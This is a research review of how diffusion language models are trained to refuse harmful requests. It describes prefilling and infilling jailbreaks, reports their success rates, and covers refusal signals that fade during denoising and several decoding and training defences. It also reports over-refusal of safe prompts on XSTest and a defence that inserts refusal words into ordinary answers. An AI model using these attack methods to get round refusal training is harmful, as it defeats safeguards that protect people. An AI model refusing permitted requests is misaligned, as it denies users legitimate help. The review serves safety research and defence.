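# Safety training and safety tools for diffusion language models

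## How diffusion language models write text, and what older safety tools assume

A diffusion language model starts from a row of placeholders or random words and turns it into readable text over several passes, working on many positions at once. Most language models in use today are autoregressive, which means they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Companies build diffusion models mainly for speed. These models pose a problem for safety research because most methods for keeping a model from helping with harmful requests, or for checking its output, were developed for autoregressive models. Some of those methods depend on the left-to-right order in ways that researchers had little reason to state when there was no alternative.

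### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model treats the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities. For a text $x$ with tokens $x^1, \dots, x^L$,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

The model computes probabilities for the next position, a sampling rule picks a token, and that token is added to the text permanently. A causal mask stops each position from using anything to its right. Because of this, the network's internal activations at a position (its hidden state) never change once computed, so software can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. The mask also allows one pass over a finished text to produce every factor in the product, so anyone who has the weights can compute the exact probability of any text in a single pass.

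Generating one token at a time is slow when a machine serves only a few requests at once. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that such a machine spends far longer moving the model's weights out of memory than doing arithmetic with them, and an autoregressive model has to move them again for each token. A diffusion model that settles twenty tokens per pass moves them far less often.

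### Masked diffusion

Most of the safety research has used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). For each training text, the procedure draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, then replaces each token with a mask symbol M, independently and with probability $t$. On average, a tenth of the tokens are masked at $t = 0.1$, and all of them are masked at $t = 1$. The network then predicts the original tokens at all masked positions simultaneously. It has no causal mask, so each prediction can use the unmasked tokens on both sides.

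The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ the damaged one and $S$ the set of masked positions. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over training texts, values of $t$ and random choices of which tokens to mask. The sum covers only masked positions, and each of them contributes the negative log of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The factor $1/t$ evens out the different damage levels. An eight-token text has about two masks at $t = 0.25$, and multiplying by four brings the total back to eight tokens' worth; at $t = 1$ all eight positions count and the factor is one. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the same reason for the weighting, and adds that it makes the loss an unbiased estimate of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO (with the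 sign flipped): a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-probability of a text.

The easiest way to see why a fill-in-the-blanks loss bounds a probability is through an equivalence that Nie and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work. If the model fills in a text one token at a time in some order $\pi$, multiplying its predictions along the way gives a proper probability for the whole text, $p_\pi(x)$, just as the left-to-right product does. If the order is chosen at random, then when $l$ tokens are still masked, each is equally likely to be filled in next, so the average loss over the masked positions is the expected loss on the next step. Adding this up over all $L$ steps gives the training loss, which for a single text is therefore the average of $-\log p_\pi(x)$ over all orders.

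The model could have reached the text by any of those orders, so its actual probability for the text is the average of $p_\pi(x)$. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and so

$$-\log p_\theta(x) = -\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[p_\pi(x)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\log p_\pi(x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the loss. The two sides are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability, and nothing guarantees this for a trained network.

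### An eight-token answer in four steps

Generation reverses the masking process. The response starts as a row of masks, with the length and the number of denoising steps fixed in advance. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position, and a remasking rule determines which predictions stay and which turn back into masks. From time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, LLaDA's sampler remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the predicted tokens on average. With four equal steps, the fractions are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so an eight-token answer has six masks left after the first step, then four, two and none.

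Suppose that the question is why the sky is blue, and that each word of the answer is one token. A run might go like this:

| Step | What the network sees | Predictions that stay | Remasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | "blue", "light" (positions 3 and 4) | 6 |
| 2 | □ □ blue light □ □ □ □ | "scatters", "than" (2 and 6) | 4 |
| 3 | □ scatters blue light □ than □ □ | "Air", "more" (1 and 5) | 2 |
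| 4 | Air scatters blue light more than □ □ | "red", "light" (7 and 8) | 0 |

A position's commitment is the moment its token becomes fixed. Here the first word of the answer commits in the third step, after most of the content. In theory the remasking rule should choose tokens at random, but LLaDA usually works better with low-confidence remasking, which keeps the predictions the network gave the highest probability. Under either rule, a token that survives one round of remasking stays to the end.

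In step 4, the network predicts positions 7 and 8 in the same pass, so neither prediction can depend on the word chosen for the other position. "More than red light" and "more than other colours" are both fine endings, but a sampler that draws the two words independently can produce "red colours". Using fewer steps speeds up generation but lowers quality, because the sampler fills in more tokens per step and such clashes become more likely.

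### Random tokens, and writing in blocks

Dream, another open model that appears often in the safety literature, uses masks as LLaDA does. DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind's open model, has no mask symbol. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds on DiffusionGemma, describes its noise as ordinary tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. Nothing marks which positions hold noise, so the training loss covers every position, whether or not it was replaced with noise, and has no $1/t$ factor.

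DiffusionGemma denoises a block of 256 tokens together, called a canvas. At each step, the sampler ranks the predictions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain each one is, and accepts them starting with the most certain until their total entropy reaches a set limit. Every other position gets a new random token. The process stops when average uncertainty is low and the most likely text has stayed the same for two steps in a row. It can run for at most 48 steps, but the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an average of about 12.

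In this scheme, a later pass can withdraw a token's acceptance and replace the token with random noise, according to *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), a study of faster decoding. The model also carries information besides tokens from one step to the next, a technique called self-conditioning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a matrix with one vector per position, which the network computes in one step and adds to its representation of the canvas in the next.

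A single canvas cannot hold a long answer, and LLaDA in its plain form needs someone to choose the length of the response beforehand. Block diffusion is the usual remedy. *RES* (2026), crediting Arriola and colleagues (2025), defines it as splitting the text into blocks of equal size, denoising the positions within each block together, and producing the blocks from left to right. DiffusionGemma works this way. It appends each finished canvas to the context, freezes it, and starts the next one from new random tokens. LLaDA's instruction-tuned version can imitate this method at generation time, which its developers call semi-autoregressive remasking. Block diffusion combines diffusion with autoregressive writing. Shorter blocks make it more autoregressive, and with one-token blocks it would be an ordinary autoregressive model.

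IESL's *diffusion/denoising LLMs*, a University of Massachusetts Amherst working group's page, lists other designs, such as insertion models, which add tokens between existing ones, and edit-based models, which revise a draft. Continuous diffusion models add numerical noise to vectors that represent words and must eventually convert the result back into tokens. The vectors often drift to points that correspond to no word, and rounding them to the nearest token then produces incoherent text.

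Work on continuous designs dwindled in late 2023. Sander Dieleman, who had worked on them, suggests in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that they were hard to take seriously because they trained almost a hundred times less efficiently than an autoregressive baseline, though he calls this speculation. There appears to be almost no safety work on insertion, edit-based or continuous text models. The studies of refusals, jailbreaks, filters and watermarks cover masked and random-token models.

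### Who builds these models

Renmin University of China and Ant Group released LLaDA in February 2025, after training it on 2.3 trillion tokens and fine-tuning it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. In December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presented Ant Group's expansion of the LLaDA series to 100 billion parameters. In June 2026, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) presented iLLaDA, which Renmin University and ByteDance developed together as a successor to the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. It keeps LLaDA's loss but uses 12 trillion training tokens, and it writes in blocks, so the length of a response no longer has to be fixed in advance. Dream was converted from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, which its developers trained further as a diffusion model on 0.6 trillion tokens.

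On eight general, mathematical and coding benchmarks, iLLaDA's base model averages 63.9, about level with Qwen2.5 7B at 63.3. After instruction tuning, it trails Qwen2.5 by 67.1 to 77.1 on a similar set of seven. Nie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received but iLLaDA and the original LLaDA did not. Reinforcement learning is one of the main stages at which developers teach a model to refuse, so an unsafe answer from LLaDA may result as much from light training as from the diffusion process.

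Google DeepMind has built two of these models. Gemini Diffusion, from 2025, is available only through the company's own interface. DiffusionGemma has open weights. Its announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, June 10, 2026), claims a speedup of up to four times. The model was built from Gemma 4, a fully trained autoregressive model, and has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for each token. It writes roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip.

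The main commercial line is Mercury, from the company Inception. Inception (2026) launched Mercury 2 in February 2026 as the first diffusion model to reason before answering. In September, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described that version as the largest diffusion language model yet trained, as far as the company knew. Mercury 3 followed on October 19. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, generates 1,068 tokens per second, handles a million tokens of context, and has better benchmark results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two autoregressive models built for speed. Customers already use it for voice support, tutoring and web navigation. The launch page gives no results from safety tests. Outside researchers have mostly studied the open models, whose weights and samplers they can inspect and change.

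### Refusal training, and why it is shallow

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good responses, including refusals, and then use a method that rewards better responses over worse ones, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained model looks robust in ordinary use. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B starts its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests in one test set.

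Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much of the protection depends on those opening words. They forced base models, which had received no safety training, to begin each response with a short refusal phrase. Llama 2's rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma 7B's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models learn from ordinary writing that an opening refusal tends to be followed by more refusal. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by raising the probability of a refusal opening and changing little else.

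To test whether real models take the shortcut, the researchers ran harmful answers through an aligned model and its base version and compared the two sets of next-token predictions position by position. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. In the autoregressive formula, the probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

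Pushing the first factor to zero makes the product zero, even if the second factor, the probability of continuing once the answer has begun, stays at one. Standard training provides little incentive to reduce the second factor, because human writers do not produce examples where a refusal follows half of a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

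Prefilling means fixing part of the response before the model starts to generate, and it exposes this weakness when the fixed part is the opening. Llama 2's chat model gave a harmful response in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57.0% when forty were. Further training can remove the refusals just as easily. Six gradient steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

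Qi and colleagues then trained the model on recovery examples, in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. Half of the training cases had a harmful opening of up to 100 tokens, and the rest had none. The rates under prefilling fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker optimizes to draw out a compliant opening, worked on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberate retraining on harmful data could still undo the protection.

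The diagnosis has held up, and *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, still treats it as true of current models. It has the model write a short assessment and a decision before the answer, so that safety training mainly shapes the decision instead of a stock phrase.

### Measuring attacks

The usual measure in this work is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge, now usually another language model, rates the response unsafe. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. They reported an attack success rate only for tests that involved an attack, and a harmfulness rate for tests that didn't. Many later papers use one name for both, so a high "attack success rate" sometimes means only that a model answered harmful requests made without an attack.

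Studies of diffusion models repeatedly use three public benchmarks. HarmBench has several hundred harmful requests and a classifier that judges whether a response carries out the request. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, which show whether a model refuses too much. StrongREJECT grades how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model refused, so a compliant but useless answer scores low. This is especially useful for diffusion models because they can produce garbled text when run with too few denoising steps, and a judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count that text as a successful attack. Success rates from different benchmarks or judges are not comparable, and even within one benchmark, a comparison between models is less reliable the more their generation settings differ.

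### Four assumptions

The most basic assumption behind the older tools is that a model writes text in the order it is read. The account of shallow refusals depends on this, since a refusal at the start of a response protects the rest only because the rest has not been written yet. The decision field in *ShallowDefend* relies on the same order, as does a filter that reads a response as it is written and cuts it off at the first bad sign. A diffusion model can settle the substance of an answer before its opening, as in the example about the sky, where "blue light" was in place two steps before "Air". Block diffusion restores the reading order only between blocks, so the 256 tokens within DiffusionGemma's canvas can still be filled in any order.

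Older tools also assume that a token is final once written. Under that assumption, a filter doesn't need to recheck a sentence it has cleared, and a log of the tokens as they appeared matches the response. The assumption holds for LLaDA's standard sampler, which writes tokens in an unusual order but doesn't change them once they are committed. DiffusionGemma, however, can revise any token on the current canvas until the canvas is finished, so a monitor that reads the canvas halfway through may see words that never reach the user, or miss words that will.

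Some older tools also assume that the exact probability of a text is easy to compute. Several methods of preference training compare the probabilities of a good and a bad response, and some detectors of machine-written text use such probabilities too. An autoregressive model computes the probability in one pass. For LLaDA, Nie and colleagues needed more than 1,000 random maskings to get a stable estimate with the training loss, or 128 with a version that fixes the number of masked tokens in advance. Both methods give only a bound on the probability. The bound also applies to a model that fills in tokens in random order, whereas in practice the sampler keeps the most confident predictions. For multiple-choice tests, iLLaDA's developers instead scored each option by revealing its tokens one at a time, the most confident first. They state that this score is not an estimate of likelihood.

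Finally, many tools that look inside a model assume that a position's hidden state depends only on earlier text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a response to the shallowness problem, relies on this. The method inserts the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a response, and reads the hidden state there. In an autoregressive model, that state summarizes only the text so far, and a simple linear classifier can use it to tell whether the text has turned harmful, more reliably as the response gets longer. In LLaDA, every hidden state depends on the text on both sides and changes whenever any token changes, which is also why LLaDA cannot use an ordinary KV cache. In DiffusionGemma, a word's hidden state depends on when it is computed. While the canvas is open, the network computes it from the words on both sides. Once the canvas is finished, the network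 processes it again from left to right, and a classifier fitted to the hidden states from that pass may not work on those computed while the canvas was open.

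## LLaDA and Dream: when a refusal forms during denoising

An autoregressive model generates the opening words of a response first, so when Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend on those words, they could not tell whether the words mattered because of their position in the text or because the model generated them first. In a masked diffusion model, position and generation order are separate, because the model can commit a token at any position in any denoising step.

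In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the instruction-tuned and base versions of LLaDA and Dream on harmful requests and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the full responses. Without any attack, the tuned models almost always refused. LLaDA-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.29% of the requests in StrongREJECT and Dream-Instruct to 1.92%, compared with 86.26% and 66.45% for their base models. LLaDA-Instruct differs from its base model only in having had supervised fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues list code, mathematics, instruction-following and structured data among the subjects of that training and do not mention safety, so the model presumably learned to refuse from the ordinary instruction data.

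### Where and when refusal words appear

About 97% of LLaDA's safe responses on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench follow the pattern of one stock apology, so Wang and colleagues could track refusals through two words, "sorry" and "can't". For each word, they recorded the denoising step and the position at which it was most often the model's top prediction. Both words peaked within the first 8% of steps and within the first 2% to 8% of positions. In a run of 128 steps and 128 tokens, that is roughly the first ten steps and the first ten positions.

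Neither result is very surprising. An English apology puts "sorry" near the front. Low-confidence remasking commits the most predictable tokens first, so a stock phrase should appear early, and the model stops predicting its words once they are committed. The measurement shows how a refusal usually forms, but testing whether the early steps decide the outcome requires an intervention.

### A phrase fixed before the first step

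Wang and colleagues gave the models a 128-token response that was masked except for one short phrase, which either declined the request or agreed to it and announced a list of steps. They put the phrase at one of five positions, from the first token to three quarters of the way through, and the models denoised the rest as usual. This is prefilling, except that the fixed text need not come at the start. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, in percent, for the cases where the phrase went against the model's usual behaviour.

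| Model and phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliant | 1.29 | 93.93 | 71.88 | 51.12 | 38.34 | 29.71 |
| Dream-Instruct, compliant | 1.92 | 74.12 | 31.63 | 20.45 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| LLaDA-Base, refusing | 86.26 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 35.14 | 35.46 | 41.85 |
| Dream-Base, refusing | 66.45 | 10.86 | 24.60 | 35.78 | 48.56 | 60.38 |

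Placing the compliant phrase at the start of the response made LLaDA-Instruct about as unsafe as a model with no safety training. Even with the phrase at token 96, near the end, the model responded unsafely to almost three in ten requests. The refusing phrase made LLaDA-Base safer, and both phrases had less effect the later they appeared in the response.

Some of the unsafe responses also contain a refusal. In one example, LLaDA-Instruct filled the space before the fixed phrase with its usual apology and a warning that the act was illegal, then filled the space after it with instructions. Llama Guard classified the whole text, but a check that looked only for a refusal at the start would have counted this response as safe.

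Wang and colleagues call the pattern shallow-step alignment, in which a model's safety depends heavily on tokens committed in the earliest denoising steps, even when those tokens are not at the start of the response. This fits LLaDA better than Dream. With the compliant phrase at the midpoint or later, Dream-Instruct gave 16 unsafe responses to 313 requests, up from six, so most of the effect in Dream comes from the phrase's position. Dream's autoregressive origins may have left it more dependent on reading order, though Wang and colleagues do not test this.

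The name also implies a closer parallel with autoregressive models than the evidence supports. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training changes an autoregressive model's predictions mostly over the first few tokens. Wang and colleagues compared tuned and base predictions only within the first eight steps and first eight positions, so they did not measure how much training changed predictions at later steps and positions.

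LLaDA's training may explain why an early phrase has so much influence. When a training response is a refusal, its unmasked tokens all come from that refusal, so the model is never trained to refuse when parts of a compliant answer are already in place. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) attribute the weakness to the same gap, arguing that a model trained without partly harmful responses does not learn to recover from them.

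### One token at a chosen step

The prefilling experiment placed every phrase before the first step and varied only its position, so the results cannot show that a token committed early in denoising has more influence than one committed later. To test timing, Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment on 100 prompts drawn from the two benchmarks and from versions altered by an infilling attack, which fixes pieces of text among the masks. They let each run proceed to step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. If "sorry" or "can't" was then the top prediction at any masked position, they committed it there, whether or not the sampler would have kept it. Otherwise, they left the run alone.

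On the base models, committing a refusal word in the first few steps lowered the attack success rate, but the benefit faded after about step 8. On the tuned models, the rate stayed low after early commitments and returned to its usual level around steps 16 to 32.

Part of the decline may come from the experiment's design. At later steps, the model may have already committed its refusal words or moved on to other text, so the intervention would happen in fewer runs and look weaker simply for that reason. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by forcing an apology into the first position, whatever LLaDA predicted, at steps from 1 to 32 of 64. It also found that earlier insertions prevented more unsafe answers.

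Those two tests used refusal words. Yamabe and Sakuma's test used compliant text, and it helps check whether a prefilled phrase is a fair stand-in for tokens the model commits early on its own. A prefilled phrase fixes several adjacent tokens at once, all chosen by the experimenter. When LLaDA has as many steps as tokens, it commits only one token in its first step, and it chooses one to which it assigns high probability. Yamabe and Sakuma came closer to this. At a chosen step, they replaced LLaDA's predicted response with a harmful answer from a model without safety training, then let the sampler remask at random as usual. At the first of 128 steps, this left a single token of the harmful answer.

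That one token raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 2% to 17.3%, averaged over three runs. A replacement at step 4 raised it to 44%, and one at step 16 to 88.7%. The rate rises with later replacements, whereas the effect in Wang and colleagues' test faded. The two results are compatible because a replacement at step 16 leaves about 16 harmful tokens in the response, so the number of tokens changes along with the timing. A cleaner test would place one compliant token at different steps.

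The benchmarks and judges differ, but the gap between 17.3% and 93.93% suggests that prefilling a phrase greatly overstates the effect of one early token. Prefilling also doesn't measure how often LLaDA would commit a compliant phrase early on its own, which it seldom does on a plain harmful request. The experiment better models an attacker who can write directly into the response.

### Refusals that fade before they commit

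If early refusals protect a model, unsafe answers might be the ones in which no refusal began to form. To test this, Wang and colleagues built a longer list of refusal words for each model. They chose words that the tuned model made more likely than the base model did in the early steps, then dropped those that were also common in answers to HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

A response contained a refusal signal if a listed word was ever the top prediction at one of its first 16 positions. The signal's persistence was the longest run of consecutive steps, before the model fixed the token at that position, in which the combined probability of the listed words exceeded a threshold of about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream.

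Of LLaDA's unsafe responses, 98% contained a refusal signal, but only 4.1% committed a refusal word. All of its safe responses contained a signal, and 98% committed a refusal word. The signal persisted for a mean of 7.41 steps in unsafe responses and 21.28 in safe ones. Dream's figures are similar. Of its unsafe responses, 96% contained a signal and 2% committed a refusal word, and the signal persisted for a mean of 4.86 steps, compared with 18.77 in safe responses.

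LLaDA's sampler never changes a committed token, so a refusal that disappears in these runs was only a prediction. The network ranks a refusal word first at one position, the sampler commits more confident predictions elsewhere, and those new tokens make a different word more likely at the original position. Correct answers can disappear in a similar way. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) describes mathematics problems on which a diffusion model reaches the right answer at an intermediate step but ends with a wrong one.

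The difference in commitment partly results from how it was measured. Nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers open with the same apology, so a safe answer almost has to commit a refusal word in its first 16 positions. The 98% figure for unsafe answers is more informative, but it is less reliable because the lists of refusal words include ordinary words, such as "but", "information" and "provide" for LLaDA and "really" and "important" for Dream. HumanEval was a poor screen for such words because solutions to programming problems contain little ordinary prose. If "information" was briefly the most likely word at position 12 of a harmful answer, that answer counts as having contained a refusal signal.

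### Refusal-Aware Early Commitment

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a decoding rule, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which commits a refusal word before it can fade. It requires no training. Besides the refusal list, it uses a list of ten words typical of compliant answers. At step $t$ and position $i$, let $m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)$ be the total probability of the refusal words and $m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t)$ that of the compliance words. A masked position passes if

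$$m_{\text{ref}}^i(t) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}}^i(t) \ge m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t) + \delta,$$

and if at least one refusal word is among the $K$ likeliest tokens there. The refusal-mass threshold $\tau$ is the one from the persistence measurement, 0.00589 for LLaDA. The margin over compliance, $\delta$, is 0.001, and $K$ is 10.

A position has to pass at three consecutive steps, which rules out brief fluctuations, so the rule cannot act before step 3. The sampler then commits the most likely refusal word at that position and relies on the model to build a refusal around it. The rule applies only to the first eight positions during the first eight steps, and it acts at most twice per response.

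These conditions are easy to meet. If, for three steps, refusal words hold 1% of the probability at LLaDA's third position and compliance words hold 0.5%, the rule commits "sorry" even if it is only the eighth most likely token.

The attack success rates, in percent, mostly fell:

| Test | LLaDA, usual decoding | LLaDA, with the rule | Dream, usual decoding | Dream, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
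| StrongREJECT | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT, infilling attack | 8.63 | 6.71 | 3.83 | 0.96 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| JailbreakBench, infilling attack | 8.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| HarmBench | 28.75 | 23.25 | 10.00 | 5.25 |
| HarmBench, infilling attack | 40.50 | 34.00 | 26.50 | 12.75 |

Only LLaDA's StrongREJECT score worsened, from four unsafe responses to five. Several improvements are just as small in absolute terms. HarmBench, with 400 requests, provides the strongest evidence. Under the infilling attack, Dream's unsafe responses fell from 106 to 51 and LLaDA's from 162 to 136.

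Two human raters also read LLaDA's responses to the infilling attack on JailbreakBench. They rated more responses harmful than Llama Guard did, but the rule reduced the share from 14% to 7% for one rater and from 12% to 8% for the other.

Wang and colleagues repeated the same test with the rule's window shortened from eight steps to two. Under the published algorithm, a position must pass at three steps in a row, so the rule could never act within a two-step window and the result should have matched the 8% of usual decoding. It was 5%, lower than with the full eight-step window. Either the experiment departed from the algorithm, or repeated runs can differ by three responses in 100, which is more than the rule's measured gain on that test.

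Wang and colleagues' attacks were also unusually weak. Yamabe and Sakuma reached 92% against LLaDA with the same infilling method on JailbreakBench, and Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) reached 97% with it in *Beyond the Prompt*. A lenient judge cannot explain the 8% that Wang and colleagues reported, since their human raters found only 12% and 14%. ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a request inside a harmless-looking scenario, succeeded 0.33% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests, 92.7% in Yamabe and Sakuma's and 100% in Hazimeh and colleagues'.

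The test with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, is more informative. Without the rule, LLaDA's rate was 48%, close to the 44.3% that Yamabe and Sakuma measured. The rule lowered it to 36%. It is unclear how well the rule would work against the stronger versions of the other attacks.

### Harmless requests

A rule that can act on 1% of the probability might also make a model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested for side effects with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. LLaDA's accuracy fell by only 0.22 points on GSM8K and 0.10 on AG News, and Dream's fell by 0.24 and 0.50. But neither benchmark is designed to measure over-refusal, which is most likely on safe requests that sound dangerous. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests that would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues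 give no results for them.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss a model's tendency to refuse safe prompts. Hazimeh and colleagues used XSTest, a set of safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, and found that LLaDA refused 12.2% of them and Dream 28.3% with no defence in place. They also tried two existing defences on LLaDA, a safety reminder in the prompt and a learned protective suffix. With either defence, LLaDA refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions, but its refusals on XSTest rose to 20.6% with the reminder and 28.3% with the suffix.

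Wang and colleagues' rule may in fact act on harmless requests. LLaDA's accuracy on AG News dropped from about 82% to 77% when the window was set to the first four positions or the first 64. The rule was apparently putting refusal words into answers about ordinary news stories, and the default of eight positions may avoid the damage only on this task.

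## Fixed text inside a response: the infilling weakness

When Wang and colleagues fixed a phrase in the middle of a response, LLaDA could use it to predict the words both before and after it. An autoregressive model cannot use the phrase to predict the words before it, because its causal mask hides everything to the right. Masked diffusion training teaches a model to fill the gaps between fixed words, which is called infilling. Programmers use infilling to complete code in the middle of a file, but attackers can also use it to get unsafe answers from a model that refuses the same requests when its whole response starts out masked.

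### A recipe with a fixed last line

In fine-tuning, LLaDA sees a request $x$ and a response $r$ with some of its tokens masked. For each masked position $i$, the loss that Nie and colleagues use rewards a high value of

$$\log p_\theta(r^i \mid x, r_S),$$

where $S$ is the set of response positions that are still visible. The procedure masks each token independently, so $S$ can be any set of positions, including the last line alone. Nothing in the input records where the visible tokens came from. In training they belong to the original response, and in ordinary use LLaDA committed them at earlier steps. If a user types the same words into the response, the network's input is identical.

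Suppose someone asks for a quick supper with eggs and fixes the last line of the answer as "Dust with sugar and serve with berries." The most likely words for the earlier lines are now flour and milk instead of cheese and onions, because most recipes that end this way are for pancakes.

Now suppose that the developers had trained the model to decline all requests for recipes, and that it does so 99% of the time when nothing is fixed. By Bayes' rule, a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would weigh the two kinds of response as follows:

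$$\frac{P(\text{recipe} \mid x, \text{last line})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid x, \text{last line})} = \frac{P(\text{recipe} \mid x)}{P(\text{refusal} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{last line} \mid \text{recipe}, x)}{P(\text{last line} \mid \text{refusal}, x)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is 1/99. If the line about sugar and berries is 10,000 times as likely to end a recipe as to end a refusal, the product is about 101, and the probability of a refusal drops from 99% to 1%. The numbers are invented and a real network only approximates this calculation, but the example shows how one line can outweigh a strong tendency to refuse.

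In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving 50 harmful requests to each of four models. The models were LLaDA, Dream, LLaDA 1.5 (which has had further preference training) and LLaDA MoE (which uses only some of its parameters for each token). Each response started as 256 masked tokens, and in some runs fixed text followed it. This text was a safety warning about the harmful task, a misleading sentence, or a misleading passage of about three sentences. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged harmful, averaged over six orders of filling in the tokens.

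| Model | Nothing fixed | Safety warning | One sentence | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 3 | 36 | 73 | 61 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 2 | 25 | 72 | 47 |
| LLaDA MoE | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Dream | 0 | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The warning is the most informative case because its content opposes the request. A warning usually follows something worth warning about, so a harmful answer may fit before it better than an apology does. The longer passage had less effect on LLaDA than the single sentence, and Mo and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote about the benefits the passage described instead of answering the request. In both cases, the fixed text seems to make the response more consistent with it, but not always more harmful.

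Dream and LLaDA MoE were far less affected. Conversion from an autoregressive model might explain Dream's result but not LLaDA MoE's, because LLaDA MoE's developers trained it from scratch, as LLaDA's did. Masked training makes the weakness possible but does not determine how severe it is.

The fit between fixed text and its position may also explain a disagreement between two studies of LLaDA. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a compliant phrase did less damage the later it appeared. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often as the fixed text moved from the first token to the 160th. Wang and colleagues used the same opening phrase at every position, while Xie and colleagues used an opening phrase at the first token and wording suited to the middle of an answer at the later positions.

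### What refusal training leaves out

In the recipe example, refusal training changed only the first ratio. Ordinary refusal training on a masked model has much the same limitation because, as Yamabe and Sakuma explained, no training example combines visible tokens from a harmful answer with a refusal as the target. But pretraining does include instructions with gaps, and the correct prediction there is always the missing instruction.

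This is the coverage argument, and newer training methods do not necessarily fix the problem it describes. For iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues mask tokens in both the request and the response, whereas training for earlier models left the request visible. This trains the model to fill in more kinds of masked text, but a refusal example still contains no text from a harmful answer.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, tested how far the effect of LLaDA's safety training extends. They took the base model's harmful answers to 150 requests and revealed them one token at a time. Before revealing each token, they compared the tuned model's predictions for it with the base model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The predictions differed sharply in the earliest steps and much less afterwards, whether the tokens appeared from left to right, in random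 order or in order of confidence. Once part of a harmful answer is in place, then, the tuned model predicts the rest much as the base model would. Wang and colleagues made this comparison only for the first eight steps and positions.

A training experiment in the same study supports the coverage argument more directly. Further standard refusal training reduced LLaDA's attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 14.6% to 5.0%, but reduced the success rate of an infilling attack only from 82.9% to 79.6%. When the researchers instead trained LLaDA to predict an end-of-text token in the gaps of harmful answers, the infilling attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time. The rate was at most 3.1% when they used an ordinary word or an unused symbol instead of that token, so the improvement came mainly from training on partly harmful responses.

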